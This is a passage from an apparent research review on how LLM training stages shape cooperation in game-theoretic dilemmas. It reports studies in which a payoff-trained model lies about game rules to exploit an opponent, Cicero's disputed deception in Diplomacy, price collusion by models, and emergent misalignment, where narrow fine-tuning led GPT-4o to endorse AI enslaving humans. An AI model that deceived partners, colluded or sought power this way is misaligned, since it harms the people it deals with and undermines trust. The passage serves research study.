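| | Donation game | Public goods game | Effect of longer history |
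|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM2** | 100, 10, 5 | 100, 38, 36 | 0.0, −16.1, −18.1 |
| **DeepSeekMath** | 96, 9, 4 | 99, 36, 4 | +0.9, −5.6, −9.7 |
| **Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3** | 89, 14, 6 | 98, 38, 30 | +1.4, −6.0, −12.9 |
| **Mistral and Zephyr** | 48, 27, 15 | 48, 54, 89 | +1.3, −2.4, −4.4 |
| **InternLM2** | 42, 31, 35 | 37, 39, 46 | −7.6, −2.3, −2.8 |
| **OLMo 3** | 2, 0, 1 | 10, 7, 13 | +1.7, −13.5, −8.9 |
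| **Qwen3 and Nemotron-Cascade** | 1, 4, 3 | 16, 53, 41 | −6.0, −10.9, −19.7 |

Of the seven base models, three nearly always donated, two almost never did, and only Mistral and InternLM2 donated about half the time. In the public goods game, preference- or reward-trained models cooperated more than their base models in four of the seven families. Average cooperation still fell, because the base models in the other three families had started at almost 100%.

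Those three may not have been cooperating in any meaningful sense. The SmolLM2 base model chose the cooperative option at least 99% of the time in five games, yet its claims in the Traveler's Dilemma averaged 4 out of 100, which is the least cooperative choice. A habit of picking the first option could explain both results. In *The Memory Curse*, the cooperative move in the public goods game had the first label, A0, while the highest claim in the Traveler's Dilemma had a later label. If the newer experiment used a similar order, a model that always picked the first label would appear cooperative in the public goods game but not in the Traveler's Dilemma. Shuffling the labels would test this conjecture.

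By contrast, the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models made sensible choices. OLMo 3's base model almost never donated, but 96% of the time it joined the Assurance project, where joining is the best move if the others join. It volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, and 30% when it cost seven-eighths. After supervised fine-tuning, these rates were 41% and 27%, so the model responded less to the cost than it had before post-training. Qwen3's base model likewise donated 1% of the time and nearly always joined the project.

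The claim that post-training adds sensitivity to incentives therefore holds for some model families but not others. It also doesn't explain why the later versions cooperated so little. With a 99% chance of another round, a player who cared only about long-run points could reasonably have kept donating to partners who did the same. The later versions hardly ever did, and their cooperation rates in the donation game fell by only about 2 percentage points as donations became less valuable.

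The memory curse is better supported than the overall drop in cooperation. Three of the base models gave nearly the same answer every time, so they could hardly react to a longer history, and this makes the contrast with later stages look larger. But in the OLMo and Qwen3 families, whose base models did respond to payoffs, the longer history also lowered cooperation more after post-training than before it.

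### Base models as predictors of people

Evidence from another task also suggests that base models are not generally random in games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. They used the probabilities each model gave to the possible choices to predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions than the post-trained model's did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

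Post-trained models beat base models by about four to one at predicting people's choices in single-round games, and they predicted the first round of longer games better. Base models became the better predictors as the players built up a history. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which makes them worse at predicting retaliation and other responses to a partner's past moves. The comparisons leave out pairs in which both models predicted people poorly, so they show that many base models carry information about how people respond to past moves, but not that all do. A model that can predict retaliation may not retaliate when it plays.

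Post-training might instead just make a model more decisive, so that a slight preference for defecting becomes a strong one. Binz, Akata and colleagues considered this explanation in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models generally predicted people's responses less well than base models did, although the effect was small on average. If the models had only become more decisive, their top choice would have matched people's responses at least as often as before, but it matched less often. In these experiments, post-training also changed which answers the models preferred.

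### Giving different versions the same past

To measure how strongly a model reacts to a particular history, Liu and colleagues showed different versions of the model identical records and asked each for one decision. Self-play cannot isolate this reaction, because changing the model also changes its partners and the history they produce together.

In one scripted record, everyone cooperated for 20 rounds, then the partners defected while the tested player kept cooperating. The prompt then stated either that this was the final round, or that another would follow with 99% probability and the goal was to maximise long-run points. In the common resource game, post-training made the models more responsive to the prospect of more rounds, which raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after preference or reward training. In the public goods game, the corresponding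 changes were −0.1, +2.5 and −3.9 points, with no clear pattern.

Another test either showed or hid real records from public goods games. When the game might continue, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 after preference or reward training. When the prompt announced a final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points, respectively. The reduction therefore grew between the two stages when the game might continue and shrank when the round was final, but this reversal could be chance because its interval includes zero.

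In a final round, a player who cared only about points would ignore the record and never contribute. The models contributed about 35% of the time when they saw the record, and more often when it was hidden. They seem to have been reacting to how they had been treated rather than calculating how to earn the most points.

This test didn't include the base models, although most of the memory curse appears between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. We therefore don't know how much of that change comes from models reacting more strongly to the same events, and how much comes from models giving each other more to react to.

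### The base model under the logit lens

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the internal layers of Llama-3-8B's base and instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned model shifts sharply toward "Cooperate" in its late layers, and the last layer partly reverses the shift. When they applied the logit lens to the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. They conclude that the tendency to cooperate comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it.

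This agrees with the behaviour of the closely related Llama 3.1 base model, which donated 89% of the time, compared with 6% after post-training. However, the lens comparison used an earlier protocol with uncontrolled random prompts. The assistant's surge peaked at about 0.80 under that protocol and at 0.95 with the later, controlled prompts, so the choice of prompts can shift the curves considerably. The contrast at the last layer is larger than this difference, but the researchers did not repeat the base model's test with the controlled prompts.

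The order of the options is also a problem here, because the prompt lists "Cooperate" before "Defect". When the researchers gave the assistant games with the neutral labels Circle and Square, the shape of its lens curve depended on which label came first, not on the payoffs. They did not test the base model with neutral labels, so its 0.99 could reflect a preference for cooperation, for the word "Cooperate", or for whichever option comes first.

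### One family through seven stages

Nvidia released several intermediate versions of its Nemotron-Cascade models, all descended from the Qwen3 base model, which allows a closer look at post-training. The table shows average cooperation, in percent, in the six two-choice games.

| Latest training stage | Single decision | 2 visible rounds | 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 |
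| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| **Human preferences** | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| **Following instructions** | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| **Mathematics** | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| **Programming** | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 |
| **Software repair** | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 |

In this model family, reinforcement learning from human preferences raised cooperation by 12 points in single decisions and lowered it by 7 points in long games with a long history.

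The next stage raised cooperation in all three settings, by 17 points with the long history. This stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses, not for cooperating. In the five games where all players have the same role, the effect of worse payoffs on cooperation also shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8, although both estimates vary a lot between runs. The model may have become more willing to cooperate regardless of the payoffs, but a change in how it handled the prompt could have produced the same result.

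With 40 visible rounds, the last version cooperated almost exactly as often as the base model, although the rate had fallen to 39% and risen to 58% in between. Testing only those two models would have suggested that post-training had no effect on cooperation. The memory curse was stronger in the last version, with a decline of 10.4 points compared with 6.4 in the base model.

### What released models can show about cause

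Affonso attributes the wide range of cooperation among released assistants mainly to their developers' training pipelines. Successive models from the same company also differ widely. The cooperation rate rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Differences this large suggest that how companies build models strongly affects cooperation, but they don't show which part of the process is responsible, because successive models can differ in pretraining data, size and architecture as well as post-training.

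Pretraining could plausibly explain why models differ in how much they cooperate. The seven small base models already ranged from 1% to 100% cooperation in the donation game, though some of that range may come from preferences for particular labels. Affonso instead suggests that pretraining gives models a shared competence in strategic games, and that developers' alignment choices make their cooperation rates diverge.

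In *M-CARE* (2026), Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round of ten matches each, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 71% of the time. The paper concludes that cooperation does not come purely from human feedback, but acknowledges that isolating the effect of feedback would require comparing base and instruct versions of the same model.

CoopShift makes that comparison, but each stage combines many changes. Model families differ in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning and in the training that follows. Only InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while DeepSeekMath uses another form of reinforcement learning and four families learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the donation game with a long history, the RLHF stage raised InternLM2's cooperation from 31% to 35% and lowered Nemotron's from 4% to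 3%. To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without it, keep everything else the same, and have both versions play the same partners with shuffled labels.

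## Fine-tuning on games, for payoff or for moral rules

Released models differ in too many ways to show which part of training made them cooperative or selfish. Researchers who fine-tune a single model on a game can choose the reward and see how play changes. They have trained models to defect, to reciprocate or to follow a stated moral rule, often with large changes in behaviour. But these models may have learned only a habit that fits the training game, rather than a general disposition.

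### Training each player on its own score

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by having each model play ten-round games against itself. Each player's reward was its own score. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played two games about dividing goods. In Split No-Comm, two players who cannot talk divide hats, books and balls that may be worth more to one player than to the other. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each player gets a share proportional to its request.

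If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, so one earns 50 and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other earns 100. Both players hold the winning hand equally often, so each then averages 50 per round.

Every model ended at the greedy level in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, only the Qwen models temporarily rose above it, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greedy play. The training therefore removed an existing tendency to cooperate only in some cases.

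How each player learns explains this result. The training method scores a move by its *advantage*, which is the player's total reward from that round onward minus the average in comparable games. It makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

In a single round, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 point more if the partner defects. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the average gain is 1 + q. Only losses in later rounds can offset this gain. If defecting lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by d, the player loses at most 4d points in that round, or 3.6d after discounting by 0.9. With q = 0.8 and d = 0.3, the gain is 1.8 points and the loss is at most about 1.1, so training reinforces defection unless the partner retaliates for longer.

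Cooperation would survive if the partner retaliated reliably, but a model that is merely friendly does little to punish defection. Each player's update also treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, although the partner is learning from the same games. Both players learn that defecting scores higher, so they defect more, and each ends up with 1 point per round instead of 3.

### When training rewards a lie

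The greedy players in Trust-and-Split usually told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Lying would not have helped them, because it could not persuade a partner who always asks for ten coins to ask for fewer.

This changed when the partner could be persuaded. In a separate experiment, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that did not learn and used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more than GPT-OSS. It sometimes misstated the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, so GPT-OSS should ask for less. GPT-OSS accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single training run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result after about 150 steps.

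Nobody had told the model to lie, so a reward for its own score was enough to produce useful falsehoods. This is evidence only about behaviour, because the researchers did not test whether the model represented "scissors beat rock" as false, and training could have reinforced the sentence just because it worked. The model also had thousands of chances to find the weaknesses of one fixed opponent, so the result does not show that a model trained this way could exploit a new partner.

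Rewarding victory does not reliably produce a skilled deceiver in more complicated games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 if their side won a game of hidden roles and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. A single win or loss reveals little about which of many statements and votes helped. More specific rewards worked better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' secret teams in Avalon rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 when that was what the reward measured, and models rewarded for steering votes learned to do so.

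### Advantage Alignment

To train players that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which some of them had earlier helped to develop for small networks. It replaces a move's advantage with a different score:

credit in round t = Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Here A is the player's own advantage and B is the partner's. The discount γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. With β = 0, the extra term disappears, leaving ordinary training.

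The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the player so far. When it is positive, the player gets extra credit for moves that help the partner, and when it is negative, for moves that hurt the partner. The method assumes that the partner is also learning and will do more of whatever raises its payoff. A player who rewards good treatment and punishes bad treatment therefore teaches the partner to cooperate.

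A two-round example shows the effect. With the paper's settings for the Prisoner's Dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the credit in round two is

A₂ + 0.5 × 0.9 × B₂ × 0.9 × A₁ = A₂ + 0.405 × B₂ × A₁

As a made-up example, suppose cooperating in round two has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and +2 for the partner, while defecting has +0.5 and −2.

| Round one went | Move in round two | Ordinary credit | Credit with the extra term |
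|---|---|---|---|
| **Well (A₁ = +2)** | Cooperate | −0.5 | −0.5 + 1.62 = +1.12 |
| **Well (A₁ = +2)** | Defect | +0.5 | +0.5 − 1.62 = −1.12 |
| **Badly (A₁ = −2)** | Cooperate | −0.5 | −0.5 − 1.62 = −2.12 |
| **Badly (A₁ = −2)** | Defect | +0.5 | +0.5 + 1.62 = +2.12 |

Ordinary training favours defection in both situations, whereas the extra term favours cooperation after a good round and defection after a bad one. The extra term does not directly affect the first round, because nothing precedes it. But once partners repay cooperation, opening with cooperation leads to higher rewards later, and ordinary credit for those rewards is enough to encourage it.

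The extra term involves a product, which is positive when both numbers are negative. When β was too large, the players could therefore raise this term by doing badly themselves. So the researchers chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting Qwen2.5-7B players cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. The table shows average rewards per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's reward first.

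| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two defectors** | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| **Two Advantage Alignment players** | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment and a defector** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment and a cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| **A cooperator and a defector** | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The trained players lost little to defectors, while unconditional cooperators lost a lot. The players also earned more than the cooperators they met, which suggests that they exploit partners who never retaliate. However, the averages for each game include two failed training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two treated cooperators as ordinary defectors do, the other six earned about 43 in Trust-and-Split, and so did their cooperative partners. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives 131 for the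 players and 114 for their partners, so the players probably still exploit cooperators somewhat in that game.

Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish players against fixed Advantage Alignment players. The new players learned to cooperate, because their partners retaliated and they could not earn more by defecting. The same selfish training had produced lies when the partner was GPT-OSS, so how a model behaves after payoff training depends heavily on whom it trained against.

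The method has not yet worked beyond the Qwen2.5 family. All three attempts with Olmo3 7B ended in malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards. A company could provide this between copies of its own model, but competitors might not share their rewards. The trained model does not need this access to play. The simpler approach of telling a model without this training to play tit for tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

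### Rewards for following a moral rule

Advantage Alignment still trains a player to pursue its own score. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the goal. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed only the previous round and called the moves "action1" and "action2". The opponent was either tit for tat or another learning model. The researchers compared four rewards.

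| Name | Reward for each move |
|---|---|
| **Game** | The model's own payoff |
| **Deontological** | −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| **Utilitarian** | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| **Game and deontological** | The model's own payoff, with the same penalty of 3 |

The utilitarian reward removes the dilemma because cooperating always raises the total payoff, from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. A model with this reward should always cooperate, and it learned to do so. The deontological reward penalizes only one kind of defection, but always cooperating is a safe way to avoid the penalty, and the model came to prefer cooperation more generally.

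With the game reward, the model learned to defect against tit for tat. Defecting earns 4 points once and then 1 per round, so over a long game it does worse than steady cooperation, which earns 3 per round. The reward for each move was that round's payoff, so the model apparently got no credit for the cooperation its move would earn in the next round. Piche's players did get credit for later rounds but still became greedy, because they learned alongside partners that retaliated too weakly.

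Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training could undo selfish training. They trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose during the second half but stayed below the level that 1,000 episodes of moral training produced. But in later tests, the retrained models played much like those that had received only moral rewards. Selfish training is therefore at least partly reversible in a small model. The researchers say they changed the model's priorities without removing its knowledge of how to play selfishly.

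### How far the moral rules carry over

The models then played four other games with the same kind of payoff table, against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers renamed the moves "action3" and "action4". The deontological models almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, whatever the payoffs, and mostly defected when the opponent had just defected.

The utilitarian models generalized worse. They kept cooperating even in a game where the total payoff was highest when both players defected. They had apparently learned to cooperate, which had always produced the highest total in training, rather than to add up the payoffs.

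Another limit is that the models' behaviour depended on the names of the moves. It changed when Tennant and colleagues kept the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action1" meant defection. The models had attached a meaning to each name and could not reverse it. Testing with new names avoided this problem but may have created a subtler one. The cooperative move, now called "action3", still had the lower number, so a model that had learned to answer a low-numbered action with another low-numbered action would pass the test.

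*MoralReason* (2025) raises a related objection, that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model learned a general moral principle. *Pedagogical Games* provides a harder test. It trained models only on numerical games, without any moral language, and then tested them in interactive settings unrelated to the games, where they took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. The improvement appeared only when the training games were repeated public goods games that suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, did not carry over, possibly because a model can do well in them by copying its partner's last move, which is of little use in a different setting.

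### Imitating a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. They specified what an agent should value, calculated its best choices and trained GPT-4o to imitate them. The game was a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy x consists of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. The agent is equally likely to move first or second.

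The self-interested agent maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs y about the opponent:

U(self-interested) = E(x, y)

The moral agent also considers what it would earn if the opponent used the agent's own strategy:

U(moral) = (1 − κ) × E(x, y) + κ × E(x, x)

This second term expresses the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act by rules they could want everyone to follow. The researchers set κ to 0.5, which weights both terms equally.

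In one of the paper's training examples, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. Both agents expect opponents to cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% of the time after a cooperation and 11% of the time after a defection, as people did in an earlier experiment. Cooperating first therefore earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 on average, and defecting first earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. Both agents cooperate when they move first, but they respond differently when the opponent has already cooperated.

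| Reply to cooperation | E(x, y) | E(x, x) | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| **Cooperate** | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

Each version of GPT-4o was trained on 400 examples with the calculation written out. In one example, the self-interested agent defects to gain 1.5 points, while the moral agent cooperates because the average payoff would fall from 81 to 62 if everyone defected in reply.

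The table shows how often people and models cooperated, in percent, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| | Opening move | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| **GPT-4o** | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| **GPT-4o, self-interested** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o, moral** | 98 | 89 | 6 |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples turned a model that nearly always reciprocated cooperation into one that never did. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when the prompt only described it as self-interested.

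The moral version adapted to the payoffs in at least one case. When mutual cooperation gave each player 45, and a lone defector got 90 and the other player 10, it reciprocated cooperation 32% of the time. This follows from its utility function, which permits defection here because players who take turns exploiting each other average 50 each, more than they would get by both cooperating.

The self-interested version looks less like an agent that calculates. For every set of payoffs, it chose to cooperate first and then never return cooperation. In the case just described, with 15 each for mutual defection, it said that opponents would return cooperation half the time and would cooperate after a defection 47% of the time. Under those beliefs, cooperating first earns 27.5 on average, while defecting first earns 50.3. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened because they chose many examples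 in which cooperating first was best. The original test of GPT-4o also limited answers to 20 characters. If the same limit applied here, the model had no room for the calculation it had practised, and the test may have hidden some of what it had learned.

Training on one game changed the model's play in others, but its play there suggests that it had not acquired a general preference for its own payoff. In the Trust Game, it returned money 55% of the time, although keeping everything always paid more. In the Ultimatum Game, it never accepted 15 points when refusing would leave it with 10.

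Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. Lu and colleagues had pairs of models set prices as competing sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price. The self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least.

### Cicero and honest intentions

An older approach built honesty into the structure of the program. Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), had separate parts for planning and talking. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned moves and the moves it was trying to elicit from the player it was addressing. The researchers also used a subset of human games filtered for truthfulness in preparing the training data, so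 that the model would learn to write messages that matched these moves. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average.

Meta's researchers presented Cicero as largely honest and said it would not intentionally backstab its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey also titled *AI Deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It next promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany it was ready to attack.

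Part of this dispute is about definitions. Cicero revised its plans during a game, so it could betray a player without deceiving them, by making a promise that matched its current plan and breaking it after finding a better move. The North Sea example is harder to excuse because the agreement to attack came before the promise. Even if each message matches the current plan, promises to different players can conflict.

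Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen games between Cicero and human players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), they concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was rather poor at deception and persuasion. Unlike current models, Cicero kept its plan as an explicit list of moves outside the language model, so researchers could compare the plan with its messages without a probe.

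### A changed representation or a changed response

Training that turns a cooperative model into a defector could change what the model represents about the game, or change only which move it makes given the same representation. The swapped names in Tennant's experiment suggest the second, but testing this directly requires comparing activations before and after training.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, made such a comparison with tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning to train models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move. The trained models succeeded on 27 to 76% of boards, compared with at most 8% for the untrained models when they had to use the same answer format. Yet probes found almost no new information in the activations of the best model. Before training, probes of its middle layers could already identify perfectly whose turn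 it was and how far the game had progressed. The probes for the strategic situation and the symmetry of the board had more room to improve, but they barely changed, with one AUC going from 0.861 to 0.856 and the other from 0.686 to 0.684.

Training did change how activations in a middle layer separated boards, which was now mainly by the stage of the game and less by whose turn it was. The researchers also copied activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect, so the model seems to compute its move late in the network.

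If the same holds for social dilemmas, payoff training may need to add very little to what the model represents. The payoffs and the partner's last move are in the prompt, so the model probably represents them before fine-tuning, and training could make it defect by changing how the later layers use them. But tic-tac-toe has no partner to betray, and the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so they would have missed a strategy it worked out while writing.

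Work on judgments about text suggests the same. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could distinguish human-written from AI-written text, but the models could not do so in their own answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers for newspaper and textbook passages but made them systematically wrong for chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. A small set of examples can therefore change a model's answers, for better or worse, without much change in what the model represents about a text. Lu's 400 examples could have worked similarly.

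In the two models where Laubrock could follow each stage of training, the weights responsible for the changed response were in the early layers, not the last ones.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's internal representations as well as its responses. People tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models share this bias while their pretrained versions barely show it, and that the fine-tuned models' activations differ more clearly between harmful and helpful cases. The paper concludes that fine-tuning introduced an internal representation of the bias. However, the tic-tac-toe results show that training can make existing information more prominent without adding any, which could also explain the clearer difference here.

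*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) provides the closest evidence from a social dilemma. Training Gemma-2-27B on the Prisoner's Dilemma with moral rewards changed its activations on moral scenarios much more than training with random rewards did. Average similarity to the original model was about 0.82 with moral rewards and 0.98 with random rewards. These scores show how much the activations changed, but not whether the model gained a representation of fairness or betrayal. The study also did not measure activations while the model was playing.

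The distinction affects how long the results of such training are likely to last. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to what a model already represents, and infers that further training may easily undo safety training. Tennant and colleagues trained a selfish model to be moral but did not try the reverse. If their training left the selfish strategy in place and only made the model less likely to use it, a short period of training on its own payoff might make the model selfish again.

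## Training data from outside games

Games make up very little of a language model's training data. Most of it is ordinary text, computer code and conversations with users, and some of this data can change how a model behaves in situations the data never mentions. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such data makes a model more likely to betray a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the link has to be inferred.

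### Stories about AI

A base model learns what to expect of an AI assistant partly from what people have written about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI could go wrong. If many of these texts describe AI systems that lie and seize power, a model may act that way when a prompt describes it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They left the training text unchanged for one model and filtered out most discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the text, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

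The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against the intentions of the people it works for. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers wrote matching documents for about two thirds of the questions and none for the rest. The table shows the percentage of the time that the base models chose the misaligned action.

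| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 45 | 40 |
| **Discussion of AI filtered out** | 31 | 22 |
| **Stories of misaligned AI added** | 51 | 40 |
| **Stories of aligned AI added** | 9 | 6 |

The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents. The stories of bad behaviour had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always chose the first option, would score 50%. Both 45% and 51% are close to that, so the 45% may mean that the unchanged model had little preference either way.

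Filtering also lowered the rate, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But adding good examples lowered it much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents they added often show an AI considering the misaligned action and then rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

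All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and training on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions and the model given the good stories did so on 9%, so the benefit of those stories survived post-training. The model given the bad stories also chose the misaligned action less often than the unchanged model, so the harm from those stories did not persist. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

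The stories also worked when they were added only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. A model trained this way scored 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

These questions measure which of two prewritten options a model expects an AI assistant to choose. They involve no partner, no payoffs and no later rounds in which to exploit trust. Tice and colleagues call the test simplistic and say it measures propensity rather than the ability to carry out a plan. They also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common at leading companies. It is unknown whether the good stories would keep a model from becoming greedy under the payoff training that Piche and colleagues used.

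### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

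Another copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight questions of this kind as misaligned, and none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this broad effect of narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, so the code alone does not cause it. They suggest that a model picks up the intention that its training examples imply. Supplying a flawed program for a lesson helps the user. In the original examples, the assistant instead harms a user who trusts it by hiding flaws in their program, so these examples have something in common with betrayal even though they contain no game.

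The training data does not have to look harmful. Betley and colleagues got a similar effect from lists of numbers that GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be evil, which they removed before training. Those lists often contained numbers with dark associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test. A misaligned model wrote the numbers, and a filter removed every list that contained any of 34 such numbers. Training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned.

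Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Yet Betley and colleagues cite work that trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sports advice and produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. The choice of training data and the standard for calling an effect consistent may each explain part of the difference.

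Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps, its skill at the task began to change before its misalignment did, but both then kept rising. They concluded that early stopping was not a simple solution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models learned the task first, but reported that stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. The disagreement is partly about how much of the intended skill a developer has to give up.

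*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. Mistaken answers written by people, rather than generated by a model, caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A few bad examples in an ordinary dataset are therefore unlikely to turn a model malicious.

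### A shared direction for bad character

The effect may be this broad because many kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same internal features. Training on insecure code would then strengthen a general representation of a malicious character, which would affect answers on every subject.

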